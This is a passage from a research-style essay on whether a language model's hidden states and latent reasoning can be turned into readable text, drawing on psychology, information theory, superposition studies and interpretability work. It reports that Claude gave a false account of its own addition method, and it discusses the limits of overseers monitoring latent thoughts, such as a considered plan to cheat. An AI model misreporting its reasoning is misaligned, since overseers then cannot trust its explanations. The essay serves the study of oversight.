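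More than one of these processes could be at work, as *When do words hurt?* argues. The paper also points out that the demands of the memory test can weaken or even reverse the effect. Which process is responsible matters a great deal for translation. If people recode the face, their words have left out something they needed. If describing a face changes how they look at faces, the words might be fine and the harm would come from producing them. If people only become more cautious, the experiments show nothing about what words can express.

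### How much of a face the words carried

Wilson and colleagues also tested the descriptions on 128 students who had not seen the video. Each student read one description and then tried to pick the robber from the eight photographs. Students succeeded 14% of the time with a description written straight after the video and 3% of the time with one written after a delay. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. People who had watched the video could often recognise the robber, but their descriptions were of almost no use to people who had not.

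The descriptions may still have been informative, because how good a description is depends on what the reader needs to tell apart. The researchers in 1990 had chosen the other seven men to fit a description of the robber, so his general appearance did not set him apart. "A young white man with brown hair" might have been enough to distinguish him from seven people picked at random from the street.

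People can convey more in words when they talk to each other. In *Let's talk about faces*, two partners each looked at one photograph and discussed whether the two photographs showed the same person. They were right 72% of the time, about 10 percentage points less than people who saw both photographs. Unlike the witnesses, the partners had their photographs in front of them, and each could ask about a feature the other had not mentioned. The commenter on LessWrong hoped readers of a translation could ask questions in the same way.

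### Problems that need an insight

In 1993, Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks studied insight problems, in which people typically get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. Solving these problems is closer to latent reasoning than recognising a face, which isn't reasoning. A classic example starts with ten coins in a triangle, in rows of one, two, three and four. The task is to make the triangle point the other way by moving only three coins.

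People who thought aloud solved fewer insight problems than people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud did not have this effect on problems that people could work through step by step. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks concluded that insight depends on processes that people cannot report, and that talking disrupts them.

Later studies have not supported this conclusion. In 2004 Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg used the candle problem, in which people have to fix a candle to a wall with a box of tacks, and found that thinking aloud did no harm. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010) gave 80 people a mixture of verbal and spatial problems, some of which required insight. Thinking aloud hurt people more on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but whether a problem required insight made no difference to the effect. The earlier results may therefore have come from words interfering with spatial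 thinking rather than with insight.

Even if talking makes a person less likely to solve the coin problem, the solution is easy to state afterwards. The two coins at the ends of the bottom row move to the ends of the row of two, and the top coin moves below the bottom row. The rows then contain four, three, two and one.

### Thinking aloud

Verbal overshadowing appears to threaten a method psychologists have long used to study problem solving, in which people say what they are thinking as they work. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended the method in 1980 by distinguishing three kinds of verbal report that researchers had often treated as the same. Someone who multiplies 36 by 24 in their head may already be thinking in words and only has to say them out loud. Someone who imagines turning a jigsaw piece has to put the image into words first, which Ericsson and Simon expected to take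 more time without changing the course of the thought. But someone who has to explain why they tried that piece must come up with reasons they might not otherwise have considered, and this can change what they do next.

Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested these predictions in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did the same task in silence. When people only thought aloud, the effect on performance was indistinguishable from zero (r = −0.03), even after accounting for whether the task was mainly visual. Describing or explaining their thoughts improved people's performance. All these ways of talking tended to make people slower.

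This contradicts verbal overshadowing less than it seems to. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler asked witnesses to spend several minutes describing in detail something they had seen earlier, not to say whatever passed through their minds. That task is much closer to the directed reports that Ericsson and Simon expected to cause changes. The 1993 study of insight is harder to reconcile with the meta-analysis because its participants did think aloud, although an average effect of zero leaves room for exceptions.

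If people perform equally well while thinking aloud, as Fox and colleagues found, then talking has probably not disturbed their thinking much, but they may still have left most of it out. Ericsson and Simon themselves held that people can report only what they are attending to. When someone recognises a friend, for example, the name comes to mind but the steps that produced it do not, so thinking aloud cannot reveal them.

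### When writing makes a language model worse

Ryan Liu and colleagues applied this research to AI in 2024, in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. Written reasoning was known to help language models with many problems, and they wanted to predict where it would make the models perform worse. They adapted six tasks from psychology that people do worse on when they deliberate or describe, and compared models that wrote a chain of thought with models that answered directly.

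Written reasoning clearly reduced performance on three of the tasks. In the face recognition task, a model saw a face and had to find the same person among five others, all of whom fitted the same verbal description. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested did worse when they reasoned in writing. In the second task, models judged whether a string of letters followed the same hidden pattern as a set of examples. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o answering directly. In the third task, models had to learn labels for a set of objects, and the labels followed an obvious rule with exceptions. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the objects when it answered directly and 12.5 when it wrote out its reasoning, apparently because it kept looking for a rule when it could have memorised the labels.

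The other three tasks gave mixed results, so what makes people worse at a task only roughly predicts what makes models worse at it. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and models differ when human limits are part of the cause. For example, a person weighing many facts about several apartments may forget some of them, whereas a model can keep the whole list in its context.

The face task resembles the recoding account of verbal overshadowing. When a model describes the face in writing, the description becomes part of the input for every later token. The image remains available, but the model may rely on the description even though it fits all five candidates. The comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because the two models differed in more than whether they wrote before answering.

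All of these models date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Written reasoning helped GPT-5 in McCarty and Morales's imagery test, even though that test was about shapes. But the test's questions and answers were in words, whereas Liu and colleagues had chosen faces that words could barely distinguish. Together, the results suggest that writing helps when text can express the distinctions a task requires and may hurt performance when it can't.

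### Reading a state without disturbing it

A witness uses the same brain to remember a face, describe it and choose from a lineup, so describing the face can affect the choice. An overseer reading a network's hidden state can separate these steps by copying the numbers to another program, which describes them while the network continues with the originals. The network never receives the description, so the description cannot replace the originals, change how the network processes its input or make its answers more cautious. The overseer can also discard a bad description and try again from the same numbers, whereas a witness's memory may have changed slightly by the second attempt.

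The description can still leave out what matters, as most descriptions of the robber did. An overseer could check for this with a lineup, giving a reader the description and eight hidden states and asking which state it describes. Guessing would again succeed 12.5% of the time. As with faces, the difficulty would depend on the alternatives. If the other seven states came from unrelated texts, "a shape made of four cells" might be enough to identify the state that stores the turned L. If one of them stored the turned mirror image, the reader would also need to know which way the short arm points.

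This separation is lost when the text goes back into the network, as in a chain of thought, or when developers train a model to describe its own latent steps. Training adjusts the parameters that produce the hidden states as well as those that produce the words, so a model rewarded for good descriptions may come to reason in ways that are easier to describe. This change need not make its reasoning worse. In the studies that Fox and colleagues reviewed, people who explained their thinking did better than people who kept silent. But even an accurate description would describe how the model reasons after the training, which may differ greatly from how it reasoned before.

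## How much text a hidden state would need

The third premise of the argument for translatability is that someone can find a text that expresses a hidden state and is short enough for people to use. We need a method to find the text, but we can estimate its length by counting.

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits. Writing it out exactly would take 65,536 / 16.6, or about 3,950 tokens, even if every string of tokens were allowed. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so a readable text with as many bits would be much longer. A model with 32 layers produces 32 of these states for every token it reads.

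### Capacity on paper and in use

The count assumes that all 65,536 bits matter. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how many bits a model can extract from one input vector. They froze the model's weights, placed an adjustable vector in front of a passage, and tuned the vector until the model could predict each token of the passage from the vector and the preceding tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, predicted passages of up to 1,568 tokens with 99% accuracy. For Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the limit was 80 tokens.

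Llama could have predicted many of those tokens without the vector. For passages from books, the vector reduced Llama's uncertainty by about 4,866 bits, or roughly 3 bits per token. That is 7% of the vector's theoretical capacity of 65,536 bits. For random words, the longest passage was only 792 tokens, but the vector supplied almost as many bits (4,541). The limit therefore seems to be on the amount of information rather than the number of tokens. At 3 bits per token, expressing the full 65,536 bits would take about 22,000 tokens of prose.

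These vectors are artificial, and a network may never produce anything like them in normal use. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that the limit on how much text a vector can hold depends on the model that reads it back, and that packed vectors do not preserve the model's abilities on other tasks as the original text would. A vector can apparently make a model recite a passage without giving it everything it would get from reading the passage. Still, the experiment shows that a single vector can hold something that naturally takes over a thousand words to express.

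### How much error to allow

Most of the bits in a hidden state don't need describing. Some are rounding noise. Many of the state's numbers rise and fall together, so a reader who knows one can guess others. Changing certain combinations of numbers may also have no effect on the network's output.

A translation can leave all of this out if it is allowed a small error. Information theorists call this a trade-off between rate and distortion. Let S be the state and Ŝ a reader's reconstruction of it from the text. Then

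R(D) = the smallest I(S; Ŝ) for which the average error d(S, Ŝ) is at most D

where I is the information that the two share. R(D) is the lowest number of bits per state, averaged over many states, that keeps the error within D.

Suppose that d is the squared difference. A single number with variance σ² then needs at most ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits. The ratio D/σ² is the share of the variance that the reader misses, and 1 − D/σ² is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reader who always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. For a state of 4,096 numbers, the formula gives these ceilings:

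| Fraction of variance explained | Bits | Tokens, if any string is allowed | Tokens of prose, at 3 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2,048 | 123 | 683 |
| 0.75 | 4,096 | 247 | 1,365 |
| 0.90 | 6,803 | 410 | 2,268 |
| 0.99 | 13,607 | 820 | 4,536 |

The true figures could be far lower. If the 4,096 numbers varied in only 200 independent directions, explaining 75% of the variance would take at most 200 bits, or about 67 tokens of prose.

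However, squared error is a poor guide to what a reader needs. The eight-number state that stored the turned L was (0, 0, −1, −1, −2, −2, 1, −1). If a text conveys the first six numbers correctly and the reader fills in zeros for the last two, the squared error is only 2, while the squares of all eight numbers add up to 12. Yet the reader can't tell which way the short arm points, and so whether the figure is the L or its mirror image.

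A better test is to put the reconstructed state back into the network and measure how much the output changes. If the network only has to answer "same" or "mirror image", one bit about the short arm is enough. Describing the same state can therefore take one bit or thousands, depending on which errors the reader will accept.

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the training of Coconut, a system that feeds its last hidden state back in as a continuous thought, as a compression problem. The model has to compress its earlier reasoning into a vector, and the error is how much worse it predicts the later steps as a result. If training solved this problem perfectly, the continuous thought would contain no unnecessary information for a translator to cut. But Coconut's training does not penalise storing more than is needed, so real thoughts probably contain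 some.

### Following every path at once

Continuous thoughts would be hardest to write out if they used their spare capacity to hold many alternatives at once. Zhu, Hao and colleagues proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) that continuous thoughts can do this for a problem called graph reachability. The input is a list of arrows between nodes, a starting node and two candidate nodes, and the task is to say which candidate can be reached from the start by following arrows. Logic puzzles often have this form. For example, "Rex is a dax, every dax is a wug, every wug is a blicket" is a path of three arrows from Rex to blicket.

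In the proof, every node v has an embedding u_v of length 1, perpendicular to the embeddings of all the other nodes. After c steps the continuous thought is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × the sum of u_v over all nodes v in V_c

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, and |V_c| is the number of nodes in it. Such a sum is a superposition. Zhu and colleagues show that a transformer with two layers can turn t_c into t_{c+1}:

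1. The first layer copies the two ends of each arrow to the position of a marker that follows the arrow in the input.
2. The second layer compares the thought with the beginning of every arrow. The product of the two vectors is positive only if the arrow begins at a node in V_c. Attention selects these arrows and adds the nodes at their far ends to the thought.
3. A filter removes faint traces of other nodes, makes the remaining weights equal and rescales the result to length 1.

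Suppose a graph has the arrows A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G, and the model must decide whether E or G can be reached from A. Its first thought is (u_A + u_B + u_C)/√3, and its second is (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E)/√5. The dot product of the second thought with u_E is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and with u_G it is 0, so the model answers E. A model that reasons in writing must name either B or C first. If it picks B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back.

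The number of continuous thoughts needed is about the diameter of the graph, the number of steps between its two farthest-apart nodes. For a written chain of thought in a network with a fixed number of layers, the best method known to Zhu and colleagues takes on the order of n² tokens for n nodes. A graph with 1,000 nodes and a diameter of 10 would therefore need about ten continuous thoughts, or roughly a million tokens.

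The advantage of continuous thoughts is probably smaller than n² suggests, because Zhu and colleagues did not prove that a written chain has to be so long. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a simplified model of how language models pass information along, that the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. It also gives methods that match or come close to this minimum. The chains that leading models wrote on such problems grew roughly in proportion to input size, and the models failed when they had to use fewer tokens. The advantage of continuous thoughts depends on the graph as well. If the nodes form one long line, the diameter is almost n and little advantage remains.

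Looped models can gain in a similar way. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a looped model reached 99.0% accuracy after 6 loops when judging whether graphs of size 32 were connected. A model that reasoned in writing reached 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64.

### How many alternatives fit in one state

The proof's perpendicular token embeddings require a state with at least as many numbers as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Real models have vocabularies of 100,000 or more tokens, but their states contain only a few thousand numbers. Zhu and colleagues point out that nearly perpendicular embeddings would allow a more compact state.

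Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, examine how much fits. Their main task is to put a plus or minus sign before each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the answer is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. After the first number the running total is 2 or −2, and after the second it is −3, −1, 1 or 3. Gozeten and colleagues trained models to produce the average of the embeddings of these totals as their continuous thought. After two numbers the target is

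z₂ = (e₋₃ + e₋₁ + e₁ + e₃) / 4

where e₁ is the embedding of the total 1, and so on. They prove that a transformer with a single layer can solve the problem by holding all 2ᵏ running totals at step k. For n input numbers, the construction uses a state of 2ⁿ⁺¹ + n + 2 numbers. That is 2,060 for ten inputs and over two million for twenty.

They also argue that a state's width must be at least proportional to B log(v/B) if B alternatives out of v are to be reliably recovered from it. This is because a superposition has to distinguish its set of B alternatives from every other set of that size, which takes roughly B log₂(v/B) bits.

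Their experiments are consistent with this. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers on a task where models had to place a sign before each of four digits, which can be done in 16 ways. The columns differ in how many of these 16 sequences the researchers averaged to make the training targets. Using a single sequence amounts to ordinary written reasoning.

| Numbers in a state | 1 sequence | 4 sequences | 8 sequences | 16 sequences |
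|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.5 | 64.2 | 67.4 | 55.3 |
| 24 | 70.4 | 88.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| 32 | 84.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 |

With 16 numbers in a state, a model meant to follow all the sequences did no better than one that followed a single sequence. With 32 numbers, following four sequences was enough.

The latent thoughts in Gozeten and colleagues' model are unusually easy to translate into words. The model makes each thought by averaging token embeddings, weighted by its output probabilities, so the tokens and their weights are known before the thought is formed. Coconut instead uses its raw hidden state, which is not guaranteed to be a mixture of token embeddings.

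### Does Coconut search in parallel?

Hao and colleagues suggested in the original Coconut paper that continuous thoughts hold several options at once. To test this, they interrupted the model after one or two thoughts and made it write the remaining steps. In one puzzle, four concepts were possible as the first step. After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different first step, "grimpus", so the first thought had not ruled out the alternatives to "lempus". Across the test puzzles, the probability was spread over several candidates after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. Hao and colleagues compared this to breadth-first search, which explores all the paths from a starting point together, one step at a time.

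This evidence is suggestive at best. An ordinary model also spreads its probability over several tokens before it writes one, and that alone does not show that it has worked out what would follow each one.

The accuracy figures are ambiguous too. On these puzzles Coconut scored 97.0%, against 77.5% for a model that wrote out its reasoning. But Hao and colleagues also trained a model by removing the written steps in the same stages without adding continuous thoughts, and it scored 95.5%. When they used identical "pause" tokens instead of thoughts, the score was 96.6%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the training schedule. The thoughts helped more on elementary maths problems, where Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 21.6% without thoughts and 24.1% with pause tokens.

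Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for superposition in three kinds of model. The first was an existing language model with no training in latent reasoning, QwQ-32B. They used Soft Thinking, a method that feeds the model a weighted average of token embeddings in place of one token. Replacing some of these averages with the single most likely token hardly changed the hidden states. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means that two states point in the same direction. One reason is that the averages were already close to a single token, with weights about as concentrated as a choice between 1.2 equally likely tokens. When the weights were spread over several tokens, these were usually prepositions or punctuation marks, not different ways of solving the problem.

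They next trained existing models with Coconut's method on Hao and colleagues' puzzles, and small models from scratch on a simplified version. They tested each model with and without its continuous thoughts.

| Model | Correct with thoughts (%) | Correct without thoughts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, already trained on text | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M, already trained on text | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M, already trained on text | 98.7 | 98.0 |
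| SmolLM2-1.7B, already trained on text | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2 | 34.1 |

The models pretrained on text barely relied on their latent thoughts. Projecting the thoughts onto the vocabulary supported this finding. In GPT-2, the final answer dominated from the start, as if the model had found it while reading the question and then copied it from thought to thought. In the two-layer model trained from scratch, the correct next node usually ranked first, but wrong neighbouring nodes kept substantial probability, as expected from a superposition.

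The score of 13.8% is well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two candidates, so without its thoughts this model must often have named neither, perhaps because its training had taught it to name an intermediate node when it had few thoughts. The drop shows that the model depended on its thoughts, but it overstates how much reasoning took place in them.

Width mattered more than depth, in line with Gozeten and colleagues' results. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared models with about 15 million parameters each. Those with 2 layers and 768 numbers per state averaged 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without. Those with 12 layers and 320 numbers per state averaged 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without, a gain of only 2.4 points.

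Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on correct paths only, and still found superposition in it. Others have built superposition in deliberately. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) reports latent steps that maintain several solutions to a maths problem at once, and in *MUX* (2026) models trained on several tokens per thought did better at search than the methods they were compared with. So continuous thoughts can hold many alternatives, but the best-known model meant to do this mostly didn't.

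That is only partly good news for translating hidden states into words, because Rizvi-Martel and colleagues defined superposition as a spread over possible next tokens. Their tests could therefore miss alternatives that a state represents in some other way. They suggest that the real benefit of latent reasoning may be that it can use intermediate results that correspond to no token. If so, a list of tokens would be the wrong kind of translation.

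### When the list gets too long

If a thought has the form in Zhu and colleagues' proof, anyone who knows the embeddings can translate it. They multiply the thought by each node's embedding and write down the nodes that give a positive result. The second thought in the example translates to "A, B, C, D, E".

The maximum length of such a list depends on the width of the state. If a state of 4,096 numbers carries one usable bit per number, it can specify any set of about 440 items from a vocabulary of 100,000. A person could read a list of 440 items in a few minutes, but a chain of 1,000 thoughts could require 440,000. The list would also not explain why the model kept some items and dropped others.

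The list can also grow as fast as the search. If every node leads to three new ones, the tenth step alone adds 59,049 nodes, and a list of them would be a correct translation but too long to be useful. The list can stay short if many branches reach the same total. Putting a plus or minus sign before each of twenty digits from 1 to 9 gives over a million combinations, but their totals all lie between −180 and 180 and are either all even or all odd, so there are at most 181 different totals. With larger and more varied numbers, every combination could have a different total. No state of ordinary width could hold over a million totals exactly, so the model would have to drop or approximate some, and a faithful text would have to specify which.

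The rule "every node within ten steps of the start" describes the whole superposition in far fewer words than a list of its nodes would. But a reader who wants to know whether the superposition includes a particular node has to repeat the model's search.

One could also name only the nodes with the most weight. In Zhu and colleagues' trained model, the fourth thought's average attention score was 2.23 for arrows on the correct path and 0.29 for reachable arrows in general, so a few names might describe it quite well. But the nodes with the least weight may be the ones an overseer is looking for, such as a plan to cheat that the model has considered but not yet chosen. An overseer who already suspects a particular plan, and knows how the model represents it, can check for it with a single multiplication, however long the full list would be.

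## Computation without words inside real networks

An overseer can check a hidden state for something with a single multiplication only if they know how the network represents that thing. Researchers have worked out the representations for a few tasks, mostly in arithmetic and counting, and traced what the network does with them. None of these computations resembles a sentence, so we can compare them with the words people use to describe them.

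### Adding by turning a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small one-layer transformer that did modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because the count starts again after twelve; in the network's sums, it started again at 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it got only those sums right, as if it had memorised them. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%.

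By then the network represented numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, where one hour is an angle w of 30°, the same method would add nine and five as follows.

1. The embedding table turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa). Nine becomes cos 270° = 0 and sin 270° = −1, and five becomes cos 150° = −0.87 and sin 150° = 0.5.
2. The layer combines the two angles using the identities

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

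   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

   which give 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of two o'clock.
3. The output step gives every possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

   which is 1 for two o'clock, 0.87 for one and three o'clock, and −1 for eight o'clock.

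With 113 numbers on a single dial, neighbours would be only 3.2° apart, and the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network avoided these near-ties by using five dials. Adding 1 turned each dial by a different multiple of 3.2°: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five dials counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output scores made its predictions worse, while keeping only those five made them better. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the layer's 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and the network's accuracy did not change.

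Not every network adds this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to different circuits. But more than one network design uses the method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator that added numbers shown as pictures relied on the same identities.

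Multiplication seemed much harder to interpret. When researchers looked for dials in networks that multiplied, they found a jumble of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the jumble to the analysis, which had arranged the numbers in their usual order. If the count starts again at 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 and look up 3⁵, which gives 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 is 7 + 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, they found a few clean frequencies and a network that multiplied by adding exponents. The network had a short description all along, but researchers needed the right concept to find it. Failing to translate a hidden state is therefore weak evidence that no translation exists.

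### Numbers on a helix

A network that does nothing but add might be a special case. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar methods in three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the hidden state for a number a was roughly

C × (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100)

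where C is a table of fitted coefficients. The first entry grows steadily with a, while each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle and returns to its starting point every T numbers. Together they trace a helix, like a spiral staircase, though one that turns at four speeds at once. The table below shows how the four circles would add 36 and 59.

| T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
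|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The steadily growing entry rules out 195.

To test whether GPT-J used the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number, then inserted the model's internal state for the right number. Inserting the real state raised the right answer's score by 8.34, and inserting only the fitted helix, which has nine components, raised it by 7.21. The helix did worse than a standard statistical summary on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so these states probably contain structure that the helix misses.

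Kantamneni and Tegmark also followed the computation through GPT-J's layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for both numbers to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. They suspect that the model adds the numbers by combining their helices with the same identities as the small network, but they could not isolate this step.

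### Counting the characters in a line

Many old emails and court rulings have lines of a fixed width. A model that continues such a text has to predict where each line will end, although it receives tokens rather than individual letters. Suppose the width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With a space and a full stop, the word takes up ten characters and only eight are left, so the model should start a new line.

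Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged the model's hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The model represents the line's width on another curve. An attention head rotates the two curves relative to each other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and it responds strongly when the count is just below the line's width.

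If the curve were a plain circle with 2° per character, a count of 42 would be at 84° and a width of 50 at 100°. A head that rotated the counts forward by 16° would respond most strongly when exactly 8 characters were left. But the peak would be broad, since the response with 30 characters left would still be 72% of the maximum. The real curve bends more sharply, which makes nearby counts easier to distinguish. A single head can still fail to distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads that apply different rotations.

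Finally, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate most words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the character count by replacing the six-dimensional part of its internal state that represents the count with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line.

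They found that a linear formula could predict the character count from the hidden state almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the model does not store the count along a straight line. People who read hidden states therefore can't take an accurate linear prediction as proof that the model stores the information linearly.

### Carrying the one

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how the same Claude model adds 36 and 59. They approximated parts of the network with 30 million "features", units that each respond to a limited range of inputs and are easier to label than ordinary neurons. They then traced how the features influenced one another.

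The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One was approximate, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other was exact but gave only the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to an answer ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got this answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same two routes.

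Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Training shaped the circuits that produce right answers, while the model's explanation imitates explanations that people write. The method it describes does give 95, but the model did not use it.

Despite the mismatch, ordinary English can still describe the computation. The model estimated the sum, worked out the last digit separately and combined the two. Researchers can also test this description by intervening on the network. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 helped the model predict the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal, which amounts to calculating 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for numbers that end in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who studies a network may therefore be able to describe its computation,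 even if the network gives a false account when asked.

The two routes could also be compatible with the helix, because its circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit and its steadily growing entry gives a rough size. Gurnee and colleagues could similarly describe the same states in their counting task either as ten overlapping features or as positions on one curve. But Kantamneni and Tegmark studied different models, so we don't know whether Claude's two routes use a helix.

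### Are these accounts translations?

Researchers explain these computations largely with formulas and plots. Formulas are not much of a problem for the claim that natural language can express any content, because they abbreviate what a person could say aloud. Plots are harder to replace with words. The counting curve, for example, has 150 average positions in six dimensions, or 900 numbers, and the phrase "a twisting curve" conveys almost none of them.

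But a reader may not need the curve to know what a state represents. If it represents that the line has 42 characters so far, those words express its content, though they leave out how the network stores the count. In all these cases, the content is a number represented in geometric form, so the non-verbal form of a computation doesn't imply that its content is beyond words.

But these cases may be unusually favourable, because researchers chose tasks where they already had names for the important quantities, such as a sum or a line width. Gurnee and colleagues note that their geometric approach is difficult to apply to concepts that are hard to measure on a scale. A network's judgment of whether an argument is persuasive, for instance, might depend on many quantities that nobody has named.

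Describing a network's method is also different from reporting what it did on one occasion. A description might be "The model compares the number of characters since the last line break with the width of the line," while a report might be "It put the count at 42 and the width at 50, so it started a new line." An overseer would usually need the report. Once researchers have mapped the curves, a program could produce such reports by finding the nearest point on each curve.

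A model's general method can nevertheless be a poor guide to what it does in a particular case. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the symbols "@@" into ordinary prose. In listings of changes to computer code, these symbols mark a place where a new count may sensibly begin. Attention heads that normally attend to the last line break now also attended to the symbols, and the model no longer predicted the next line break correctly. A program that always reported "it counted from the last line break" would have been wrong here. Most of the other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, so ordinary testing might easily have missed the problem.

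Finding these accounts also took a lot of work. Nanda and colleagues mention "significant amounts of manual effort" for a one-layer network. Gurnee and colleagues began by training simple classifiers on the hidden states and copying states between runs, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. Features gave them a starting point, although they could not tell what many of them did until they tested them on artificial texts. They still don't know how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

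Automation has not yet removed this difficulty. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* finds features that track position in open models, but reports that automatically written labels often miss their role in counting. Gurnee and colleagues expect that AI agents could write better labels. At present, the evidence for the third premise of the argument for translatability, that someone can find the text, comes from a few simple computations that experts studied at length.

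### Looking at the rotating shapes

Another reply on LessWrong to the objector's example of rotating shapes was that a model that handles pictures as tokens could output an image, or even a video, of the shapes turning for people to look at. Natural language would then no longer be the only medium of translation, but an overseer would not have to picture the shapes from a description.

However, a model that draws rotating shapes on request may be producing a plausible illustration of a rotation it never performed, much as Claude wrote about carrying the one without having done so. Even an accurate picture of the turned L would not show whether the model had accepted it as the answer or was only considering it.

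Some recent models produce something closer to an internal picture. They generate a few continuous thoughts, called visual latent tokens, between a start marker and an end marker, then continue in text. *Sketch-in-Latents* (2025), for example, presents a model that alternates between written reasoning and "latent sketch tokens". Developers usually train the tokens to resemble the encoding of a helpful picture, such as an enlarged part of the original image or a drawing of the next step.

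At least one system can turn such tokens into pictures. *Latent Sketchpad* (2025) adds a component that generates visual latents while a model plans a route through a maze, and a separate decoder that draws them as sketches, so an observer can follow the route as the model plans it. On 500 test mazes, the addition raised Gemma3's success rate from 70.0% to 72.2% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 52.6% to 53.0%, a difference of two mazes. GPT-4o improved from 8.6% to 12.4% when it received the sketches. The gains for Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL are too small to show how much those models relied on the visual latents. A direct test would alter the latents so that the sketch showed a different route, then check whether the model's moves changed to match.

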